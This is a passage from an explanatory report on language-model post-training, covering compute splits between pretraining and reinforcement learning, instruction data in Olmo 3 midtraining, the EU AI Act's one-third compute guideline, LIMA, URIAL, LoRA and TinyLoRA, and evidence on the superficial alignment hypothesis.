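Here L is the loss after pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning and C_ref a fixed reference amount of that compute. The term f(L) is the score the model reaches with C_ref, and g(N, T) is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Both improve with more pretraining, so a model trained on more games starts higher and learns faster from its attempts, which is why starting reinforcement learning early did not help. The researchers used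 the formula to search for the best way to divide compute at each budget. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice and 28% where the 680-million-parameter model was.

The answer changes if the model gets 16 tries at each puzzle and needs only one success. By this measure, reinforcement learning barely improved the larger models, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute.

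These percentages are not a reliable guide for large assistants. The biggest budget in the search was 10²¹ FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts the same gain for every tenfold increase in compute, and a model can't solve more than 100% of the puzzles. Shen and colleagues found that lower pretraining loss predicts better results after reinforcement learning, using a 1-billion-parameter model trained largely on mathematical text. Cursor found a similar relationship in a small experiment with a Qwen coding model, but neither experiment tested how best to divide a budget.

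The theoretical model of Patel and colleagues predicts a different split for large budgets. Pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the total budget and then falls. The best share for reinforcement learning is also larger when the supervised examples contain more errors. Their model is much simpler than a language model, so it remains unclear what happens at the largest budgets.

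Composer's 75% or 85% is far above anything in either study, but Moonshot had already paid for pretraining Kimi K2.5, so Cursor only had to decide how much training to add. Cursor's split therefore doesn't show what would be best for a developer who has to pay for both pretraining and post-training.

### Instruction data in midtraining

The 100-billion-token midtraining mixture for Olmo 3 contains a great deal of material that looks like post-training data. The totals below add up the sources that Ettinger and colleagues list:

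| Kind of data in the midtraining mixture | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 billion | 16.3 million |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion | 128 million |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3 billion | 3.3 million |

The instruction data comes from FLAN and the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier project from the same institute. Language models produced the questions and answers, partly from Reddit discussions and Wikipedia passages.

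For comparison, the supervised run for Olmo 3 Instruct covered 3.4 billion tokens in two passes, so the fine-tuning set has about 1.7 billion. The number of examples gives a similar estimate, since 2.15 million examples at about 760 tokens each, the average in Tülu 3, make 1.6 billion. Midtraining contained more than three times as many tokens of instruction data as the fine-tuning set, and over seven times as many examples. If the questions and answers are counted too, it had about 12 times as many tokens. Some of the material overlaps, because the fine-tuning set also draws on FLAN and Tülu 3. Midtraining had much less written-out reasoning than the fine-tuning set for Think, with 8.3 billion tokens compared to roughly 22 billion.

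The Olmo team left the chat template out of midtraining and separated the messages in the Tülu 3 data with blank lines, because a base model that had seen the template's special tokens in midtraining produced them in its answers. In a trial, this reduced the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer extract the answers. With a template written in ordinary text, the score was 46. Supervised fine-tuning therefore still has to teach the format of a conversation and the token that ends a turn, but the model has already seen millions of requests followed by answers.

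The Olmo 3 base model has already trained on more than 16 million examples. If 1,000 more turn it into a good assistant, that is poor evidence that fine-tuning alone makes the assistant, and equally poor evidence that a model picks up the necessary abilities from ordinary text. InstructGPT is a better test of both ideas because it was built from GPT-3, which predates the practice of including such examples in a base model's training.

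Nobody has measured how much fine-tuning the instruction and reasoning data in Olmo 3's midtraining replaces. Ettinger and colleagues compared two midtraining mixtures of equal size, one with this data and one without. The average score on tests for base models was 50.7 with the data and 48.8 without it, and the largest gain, 5.6 points, was in mathematics. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the instruction data from that of the reasoning data, and the scores are for the base model, not the assistant made from it. Collections such as FLAN can also contain test questions. The team found many and removed them from the final mixture, but similar data may have inflated the scores of other base models.

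Unlike the growth of reinforcement learning, this change barely affects how compute is divided. Training on instructions and answers now begins earlier, but it is still a small part of the total. All 28.3 billion tokens in the table amount to about 0.5% of the 5.5 trillion used in the first pretraining stage.

### The European Union's one-third guideline

The share of compute also has a legal use. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, and many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. The European Commission's final guidelines on these obligations date from 18 July 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A company that modifies a model may become a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues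 Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). An indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects fine-tuning to exceed the threshold only in exceptional cases. A company that does exceed it has obligations only for its modification. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that businesses making small changes should not carry the full burden.

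The table shows where the training described so far would fall if a company applied it to someone else's model. The comparison is approximate because the table mixes counts of arithmetic operations with GPU-hours.

| Further training | Share of the base model's compute | Compared with the one-third line |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct, supervised stage | 0.06% | about 1/540 |
| InstructGPT, supervised stage | 0.13% | about 1/250 |
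| InstructGPT, preference-trained model | 1.6% | about 1/20 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, extra reinforcement learning | 11.6% | about 1/3 |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | over 3 times |
| Composer 2 | about 300% | about 9 times |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | about 17 times |

Ordinary instruction tuning falls far below the threshold. For a 32-billion-parameter model pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, a company would have to fine-tune on more than 1.8 trillion tokens to cross it, or over 1,000 passes through the Olmo 3 Instruct set. The substitute limit of one third of 10²³ FLOP is stricter for a model of this size, but it still allows about 174 billion tokens, or roughly 100 passes.

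Cursor's training is well above this threshold, while turning a base model into an assistant is well below it. Yet instruction tuning can change what people can do with a model more than a large amount of further pretraining would. The underlying legal test is whether the change is significant, and compute is only a rough guide to that.

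## How few examples, parameters or prompts are enough

Instruction tuning needs little compute and can work with surprisingly few examples. Researchers have also cut the number of parameters that training changes, and some have replaced training with a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) treats training on few examples, changing few parameters and prompting as three ways to adapt a pretrained model by adding very little information to it.

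### A thousand chosen examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. The researchers took 400 examples from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from how-to articles on wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from an older task collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the requests to vary but the answers to have a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers of moderate length and dropped any written in the first person. The set has about 750,000 tokens. Training on it for 15 passes takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6ND rule, or roughly three GPU-hours at the speed of the Olmo 3 run.

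Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been through preference training. They preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57% of prompts. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same Llama model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which is the most informative comparison because only the training data differed.

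The test was fairly lenient. Team members wrote 230 of the 300 prompts and had been in close contact with the colleagues who wrote training examples, so the prompts and the examples share some assumptions. Each prompt was a single request, and crowd workers chose the answer they preferred without having to check facts. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated half excellent and 12% failures. They add that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak answer. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with a malicious purpose.

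Zhou and colleagues tested what made the examples effective by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama on different sets and having ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples in each set, the model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered answers. It also scored higher than the model trained on wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer a "how to" question. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference.

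The comparison with wikiHow is the weakest of these because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the two sites differ in more than variety. The result on quantity only covers adding more of the same kind of data, so it doesn't conflict with the Olmo team's use of two million examples. Many of those examples teach skills, such as programming and tool use, that would barely affect a general grade for helpfulness.

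However, adding a few examples of a kind missing from the training set can improve a model a lot. LIMA's original 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent responses from 45% to 76% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46. Ten conversations are a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop in failures.

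Later work casts some doubt on the need for LIMA's careful selection. *Long Is More for Alignment*, by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, simply used the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard datasets. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, acting as judges, consistently preferred the resulting models to ones trained on LIMA's examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long responses contain more to learn and are harder to overfit. The judges may instead have favored longer answers, a bias that the Olmo team had to correct for in its own preference data.

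### Training without instructions, or on one task

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained base models on only the responses from the LIMA examples, so nothing in this training connected a request to its answer. They used AlpacaEval to compare each model with the same base model trained on the complete examples, where a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. The models trained on responses alone won 43.3% of comparisons for Llama 2 7B and 43.7% for OLMo 7B. Without any further training, the base models won 2.4% and 4.7%.

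This is possible because a base model already connects requests with suitable answers. Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model satisfies

p(right response | instruction) > p(response to another instruction | instruction)

Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the response that matched an instruction than to a response to a different instruction for 80.4% of pairs before any fine-tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model may assign the highest probability to a second request, a lower one to a recipe, and a still lower one to a travel plan. Training on responses makes recipes and travel plans both more probable, so the recipe can become more likely than the second request while remaining more likely than the travel plan.

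The researchers tested two simpler explanations. The model might have picked up what to do from the words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template, but when the researchers replaced these labels with A and B, Llama 2's win rate was still 41.8%. Some responses also restate the question, which could reveal the instruction. When the researchers rewrote those responses, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%.

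Next, they kept the instructions but trained each model on only one kind of task. The table shows how often these models beat the instruction-tuned version on general requests.

| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
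| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems could write a biography when asked. The model trained on mathematics used the notation of its training examples for similar problems and ordinary prose for most other requests, though it still tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number. Only the model trained on chess data failed, answering nearly everything with a chess game.

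These win rates are easy to overrate. The opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, far weaker than the assistants people were using in 2024. A win also doesn't mean that an answer was right. When asked how the US states got their names, one of the single-task models wrongly said that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent.

The OLMo results help address the concern about instruction data in midtraining, because OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any in this version. It still behaved much like Llama 2, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. The effect therefore doesn't require deliberately added instruction data, although both models were trained on many questions and answers from the web.

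### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

If so many kinds of training produce an assistant, the difference between the two models' predictions may be small. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured it directly. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and looked up where the tuned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions. They sorted tokens into three classes:

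| Class | Rank in the base model's predictions | Share for Llama 2 7B and its chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4 or lower | 7.8% |

After writing "two American comic book" in an answer about the creators of Superman, the chat model gave "artists" the highest probability, 48%. The base model ranked "writers" first at 58% and "artists" third at 13%, which makes "artists" a marginal token. Shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal. Names and facts were mostly unshifted. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and grew more alike as it went on. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

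The method helps the base model considerably, because at every position it receives the tuned model's text up to that point. On its own, a base model would have to generate the opening words, and might write another question instead of an answer. Even 7.8% is about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer.

Even when few tokens change, the changes are not necessarily simple. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but there is no easy way to find and correct the other 5%. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a chat model, adding up a bakery bill of $694, wrote a 6 where the base model's most likely token was an 8. That change determined whether the answer was correct, while most of the other changed tokens affected only its layout.

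### A prompt in place of training

Since the differences were mainly in style, Lin and colleagues tried to supply the style with a prompt. Their prompt, called URIAL, contains general instructions for an assistant and three example questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The answers are written in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, usually a numbered list, and a closing remark. One answer politely refuses to help torture a friend who stole some money.

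GPT-4 rated answers to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 4.33 with the URIAL prompt and 4.47 in Meta's chat version. With stronger base models, the prompt scored higher than fine-tuning. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after its developer's fine-tuning, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 as a chat model. People who compared 100 pairs of answers called more than 70% of them ties and preferred URIAL in most of the rest.

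Some of this success may come from judges rewarding style. With plain, short example answers, Llama 2 7B got an average score of 3.18, and restyling those answers and adding instructions raised it to 4.33. The rating for factual accuracy rose from 3.56 to 4.16, though the prompt contained no facts about the questions. Fuller answers may contain fewer errors, but judges may also trust well-organised answers more. The long prompt also uses what developers had already learned from building tuned assistants, so it doesn't show that anyone could have found this style without building those assistants first.

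LIMA's examples and URIAL do less well on tests with definite answers. Chen and colleagues compared them with Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B. The harm score measures how harmful the responses to dangerous requests are, so lower is better.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
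| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| Meta's chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

Neither short method came close to the chat version in mathematics or truthfulness. With the 13-billion-parameter model, URIAL scored 17.7% on GSM8K, compared with 32.4% for the chat version. Training on LIMA's examples made the smaller model more willing to help with dangerous requests, plausibly because the set teaches a model to comply and contains only 13 examples of refusing. URIAL, which has a refusal among its three examples, did far better on safety.

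Lin and colleagues acknowledge that programming, mathematics and acting as an agent may still require training. For longer conversations, they offer a case study about a cocktail rather than a systematic test.

### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues went further and replaced training with rules simple enough to write by hand. At each step, a short program gives every token w a score s(w) and combines it with the base model's probability:

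p(w) = p_base(w) × exp(s(w)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A score of zero leaves a token's relative probability unchanged, while a score of −5 makes the token about 150 times less likely relative to the others.

One rule makes the end-of-text token more likely as the response gets longer. It adds 15 times the response's length in tokens, divided by 250, to that token's score. After 100 tokens it adds 6, which makes the token about 400 times as likely as it would be without the rule. Another rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared in the response. The remaining rule adjusts the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It makes some less likely, such as "I", "should" and the symbols that open a new turn in the template, and slightly favours others, such as line breaks, list markers and exclamation marks.

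With these rules and no training, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, while the plain base model won 2.4%. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the ending rule, to 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and to 16.3% without the 15 fixed scores.

None of the rules refers to the content of the request, so the base model must have supplied the connection between question and answer. However, Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of 56 requests. The rules also fix faults that come partly from the way the models generated text. A base model that always takes the most probable token easily repeats itself or runs on, and two of the three rules directly prevent this. The researchers consider only one of the paper's three sample answers really good.

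### Low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a much smaller number. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices, tables of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves such a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The rank r limits how complicated the change to W can be. At rank 1, every row of the change is a multiple of a single row.

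For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the counts are:

| Training method | Calculation | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 65,536 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 1 × (4,096 + 4,096) | 8,192 |

Rank 8 therefore means training 0.4% of the parameters in this matrix. Across all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, even rank 1 means training about 3 million parameters.

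LoRA reduces compute much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters. Full fine-tuning of a model with N parameters takes 6N operations per training token, and 2N of those calculate how to adjust each parameter. LoRA avoids nearly all of these 2N, which leaves about 4N, or 67% of the total. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to experiments that John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, gives the same figure. It also reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning if developers set it up correctly.

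Another summary of those experiments, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, lists the conditions. The dataset must be small or medium-sized, or the training must be reinforcement learning, which provides little information per attempt. LoRA should be applied to the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. It needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and it handles large batches less well.

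In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), LoRA at its usual low ranks learned less than full fine-tuning did from programming and mathematics data. The training sets had about 100,000 instruction pairs or, for further pretraining, 20 billion tokens, and their size probably explains part of this less favourable result. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures even when the scores match.

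### Thirteen parameters

Reinforcement learning can work with far smaller updates than rank-1 LoRA allows. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, started from an existing method, LoRA-XS, which breaks each matrix W down into its strongest directions and trains only a small square matrix R that recombines them:

W′ = W + U S R Vᵀ

U, S and V come from W and stay fixed. At rank 1, R is a single number, but each adapted matrix needs its own. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a later study of the same methods, counts 196 for Qwen2.5 7B. Morris and colleagues' version, TinyLoRA, builds R from fixed random matrices multiplied by trainable numbers, and lets several of the model's matrices share the same numbers. Using one number for each group of up to 16 matrices gives 13 trainable numbers in total, which take up 26 bytes.

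Morris and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with GRPO, which compares several attempts at each problem. The model solved 91% of the test problems with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%. They suggest that a model trained by imitation has to store every detail of the example solutions, whereas one trained with a reward can learn just what matters for success. However, the supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written, which may also have contributed to the gap.

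The gain from training those 13 parameters is unclear because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. One is 76%, which would make the gain 15 points. The other, in a table that takes its baselines from an earlier project, is 88.2%, which would make the gain about three points. Compared with the higher baseline, the small supervised updates made the model worse.

The evidence from harder problems is better. Training the same model on difficult competition mathematics raised its average over six tests from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trainable parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Nearly two thirds of that improvement came from AIME and AMC, two competitions with only 30 and 40 problems, so the exact fraction is uncertain.

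Results also depend heavily on the model. Llama 3 generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen for the same performance, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and mainly learned to write longer solutions, which would take few parameters. Larger models needed smaller updates. The tests covered only mathematics.

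A small update can still require a lot of training. The GSM8K runs went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts, and the researchers tried several learning rates for each size of update. The main experiments also started with instruction-tuned models, so the 26 bytes improved an existing assistant's mathematics rather than turning a base model into an assistant. An earlier project, *Tina* (2025), similarly used LoRA and reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions.

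## The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why 1,000 examples were enough to make LIMA, their assistant. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their term for the later training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write an assistant's answers, as well as exam papers, forum arguments and other kinds of text found on the web, and fine-tuning only makes it produce the answers instead of the rest.

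### The argument from small data

Zhou and colleagues drew a prediction from the hypothesis: if alignment is mostly about style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough. LIMA's success matched this prediction, and they took it as strong support. But other theories could lead to the same prediction, so the argument also needs the premise that a small dataset can't carry much knowledge or many abilities. With that premise, if a small dataset is enough to make an assistant, the base model must already have had the knowledge and abilities the assistant uses.

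The premise that a small dataset can teach a model only a little is very plausible for facts. LIMA's 750,000 tokens come to 2.25 million bits, or about 280 kilobytes, at three bits per token, Toby Ord's typical figure for pretraining. This is far too little to hold what the model knows about cooking, history and programming. The first pretraining stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used nearly eight million times as many tokens.

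The premise is weaker for abilities, because a general method can be short enough to teach with little instruction. A child who can add single digits but doesn't know how to carry will get many long sums wrong, and a few sentences of instruction can fix that. A few examples might likewise teach a model the one step it lacks. The premise also doesn't cover post-training as developers now do it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, 60,000 times as many as in LIMA's examples.

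Whether a little data is enough depends on what the assistant has to do. The main evidence for LIMA was that people often liked its answers. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects that the LIMA paper reported no benchmark tests. It argues that the prediction about small data is false, so the hypothesis must be too. That follows only if the hypothesis implies the prediction, which is doubtful. Even if every ability comes from pretraining, a model might need many examples before it uses an ability reliably.

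### How scores grow with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the prediction on tasks that standard benchmarks can score. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples in mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step factual questions. The score P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

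P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.8. Each new example adds less than the one before, but the scores kept rising as the researchers added data. Better base models scored higher throughout, and larger models gained more from extra examples. But each curve was fitted to only about six points, so other slowly rising curves might fit just as well.

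In a second experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with solutions. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems and the other copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the more accurate copy's 0.24% of the time. On multi-step factual questions, GPT-4o did choose the more accurate model's answers more often. But a model can win most comparisons while getting most of its answers wrong, so win rates are poor evidence of capability.

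The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Most formatting errors were gone after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. They conclude that a model's capabilities don't come entirely from pretraining, or at least that post-training teaches the model to apply them effectively.

The two halves of that conclusion are very different claims, and the curves are consistent with either. Scores would rise in the same way if the model already had the ability and each batch of examples made it use that ability slightly more often. A better test would use something the base model is known to lack.

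### Whether fine-tuning adds facts

Recent news is the easiest thing to test, because a model can't have learned about events after its pretraining data ends. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 events from after March 2023, the cutoff they give for Llama 3 8B. For each event, they wrote a direct question and a follow-up that needs one more step. For example, Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the follow-up asks who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a version they had already trained on multi-step questions containing no new facts.

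| Condition | Base model, direct | Base model, follow-up | Reasoning-trained, direct | Reasoning-trained, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| After fine-tuning on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| Event given in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The large gains on direct questions show little more than memorization, because the fine-tuning set contained those same questions. But it didn't contain the follow-up questions, and accuracy on those also rose by 25 points or more, so "no new facts" is false as a strict rule. The phrase "almost entirely" in the original statement does allow for exceptions, and 100 facts are a tiny addition to what a model learns in pretraining.

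The reasoning-trained model's advantage is harder to explain if post-training changes only style. Its earlier training was unrelated to the events, but it was later better at both learning about them and using what it had learned.

### Whether fine-tuning adds abilities

It is less obvious what counts as a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that only makes the model more reliable at a behaviour the base model could already reach, and "creation" for training that expands what the model can reach. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can do either. The distinction is hard to apply to ordinary models because nobody knows everything in their pretraining data, so some researchers have built models with known gaps.

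Li, Zeller and colleagues (*LittleLearner*, 2026) filtered a large web collection down to 88 billion tokens of text suitable for American elementary schools, up to fifth grade, and pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on it. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the model answered that it is a cat with two faces. They also trained a control model with the same design and training recipe on unfiltered text. Both models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

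Both models improved on elementary mathematics. On harder problems, the control improved considerably and LittleLearner only modestly, so the gap between them widened. It made no difference whether LittleLearner's reinforcement learning used elementary problems or problems from all grades.

The experiment's design limits how strongly this result supports the claim that post-training adds no abilities. LittleLearner's supervised examples were all at elementary level, so it encountered advanced mathematics only as problems to attempt, and it received no reward for problems it never solved. The experiment shows that practice doesn't close the gap within the budgets tested, but it didn't test whether worked solutions to advanced problems would.

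*Physics of Language Models* (2026) also reports a discouraging result, in a case closer to that one. A model pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions had not learned to correct mistakes. Post-training taught it to do so only when the whole model was fine-tuned for about as long as it had been pretrained.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, got a different result with models that could perform each part of a skill but couldn't combine the parts. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. They performed each operation almost perfectly, but on 150 problems that combined the two in sequences of two to four steps, every model failed in all of its 9,600 attempts. Qu then fine-tuned copies on 100 or 300 worked combinations and applied the same reinforcement learning (RL) to every version.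 The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No combinations, before → after RL | 100 combinations, before → after RL | 300 combinations, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without worked combinations, reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models. Gemma improved because it solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which gave the algorithm something to reward. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has no general answer, because the result depends on what the base model can already do.

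The worked combinations are even more relevant to the argument from small data. A hundred of them gave Gemma an ability it had never shown in thousands of attempts, raising its success rate from zero to 54.8% before any reinforcement learning. Each example's five random digits hold about 17 bits, and the choice of operations adds a few more, so the whole set carries only about 2,000 bits beyond the two rules that the model already knew.

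One can still call this elicitation, since the model already had both parts. But the fact that a little data was enough doesn't show here that the ability was already there, unless having the parts counts as having the ability. The models and puzzles are tiny, and Qu leaves open whether ordinary mathematics behaves the same way.

For everyday chat, the evidence fits elicitation better. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) gave base models some example answers and rough hints about what a response should contain. The base models' responses then resembled those of tuned models as closely as the tuned models' responses resembled one another. But the hints supplied part of the content.

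### Whether only the style changes

Chen and colleagues tried to isolate style by retraining only a model's last layer. Most of the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, from which the output layer, a matrix W, computes the token scores. The researchers left everything else as it was in the base model and added a trainable correction ΔW to this layer:

scores = (W + ΔW) h

Researchers trained a correction to the model's output to reproduce the chat version's token probabilities on the same text. The correction could change the model's choice of words, but not how it processed the text before that choice. The researchers call whatever the model learns this way superficial knowledge.

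| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| Base model with retrained output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
| Meta's chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

The new output layer alone fully matched the chat version in refusing dangerous requests and avoiding toxic text. On average, it recovered 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. The claim that only style changes is false by this test, though more than half of the improvement in mathematics counts as style.

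The bakery problem mentioned earlier shows how that can happen, because imitating the layout of a good answer corrected the model's method but not its addition. The base model added the three prices per dozen and answered $203. With the retrained output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and worked out the cost of each kind of pastry correctly, but then added the three amounts to $894 instead of $694.

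The weak point is the assumption that whatever an output layer can learn is superficial. In Llama 2 7B, this layer has about 131 million parameters, enough to learn much more than a few habits of style. Important changes elsewhere in the network can also be very small, as when training 13 parameters improved Qwen's mathematics.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that post-training affects more than style and more than the end of the network. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds of text apart both before and after post-training. The models' own answers were poor, and on average post-training made them worse. But post-training corrected several base models' wrong answers about true and false statements containing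 a "not", although classifiers could already tell true from false using those base models' activations.

These results fit the idea that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and later training changes how the model uses it. But turning a wrong judgment into a right one, or vice versa, is more than a change of format. The change also starts early in the network. In one model, Apertus, replacing just the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers with those from the fine-tuned version pushed its judgments of textbook summaries from above chance to below it.

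### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, accepts much of the hypothesis but rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), he compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team starts the season with, and post-training to the aerodynamic changes that then improve the car a great deal. He gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, a small model whose average score he and his colleagues raised from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining untouched.

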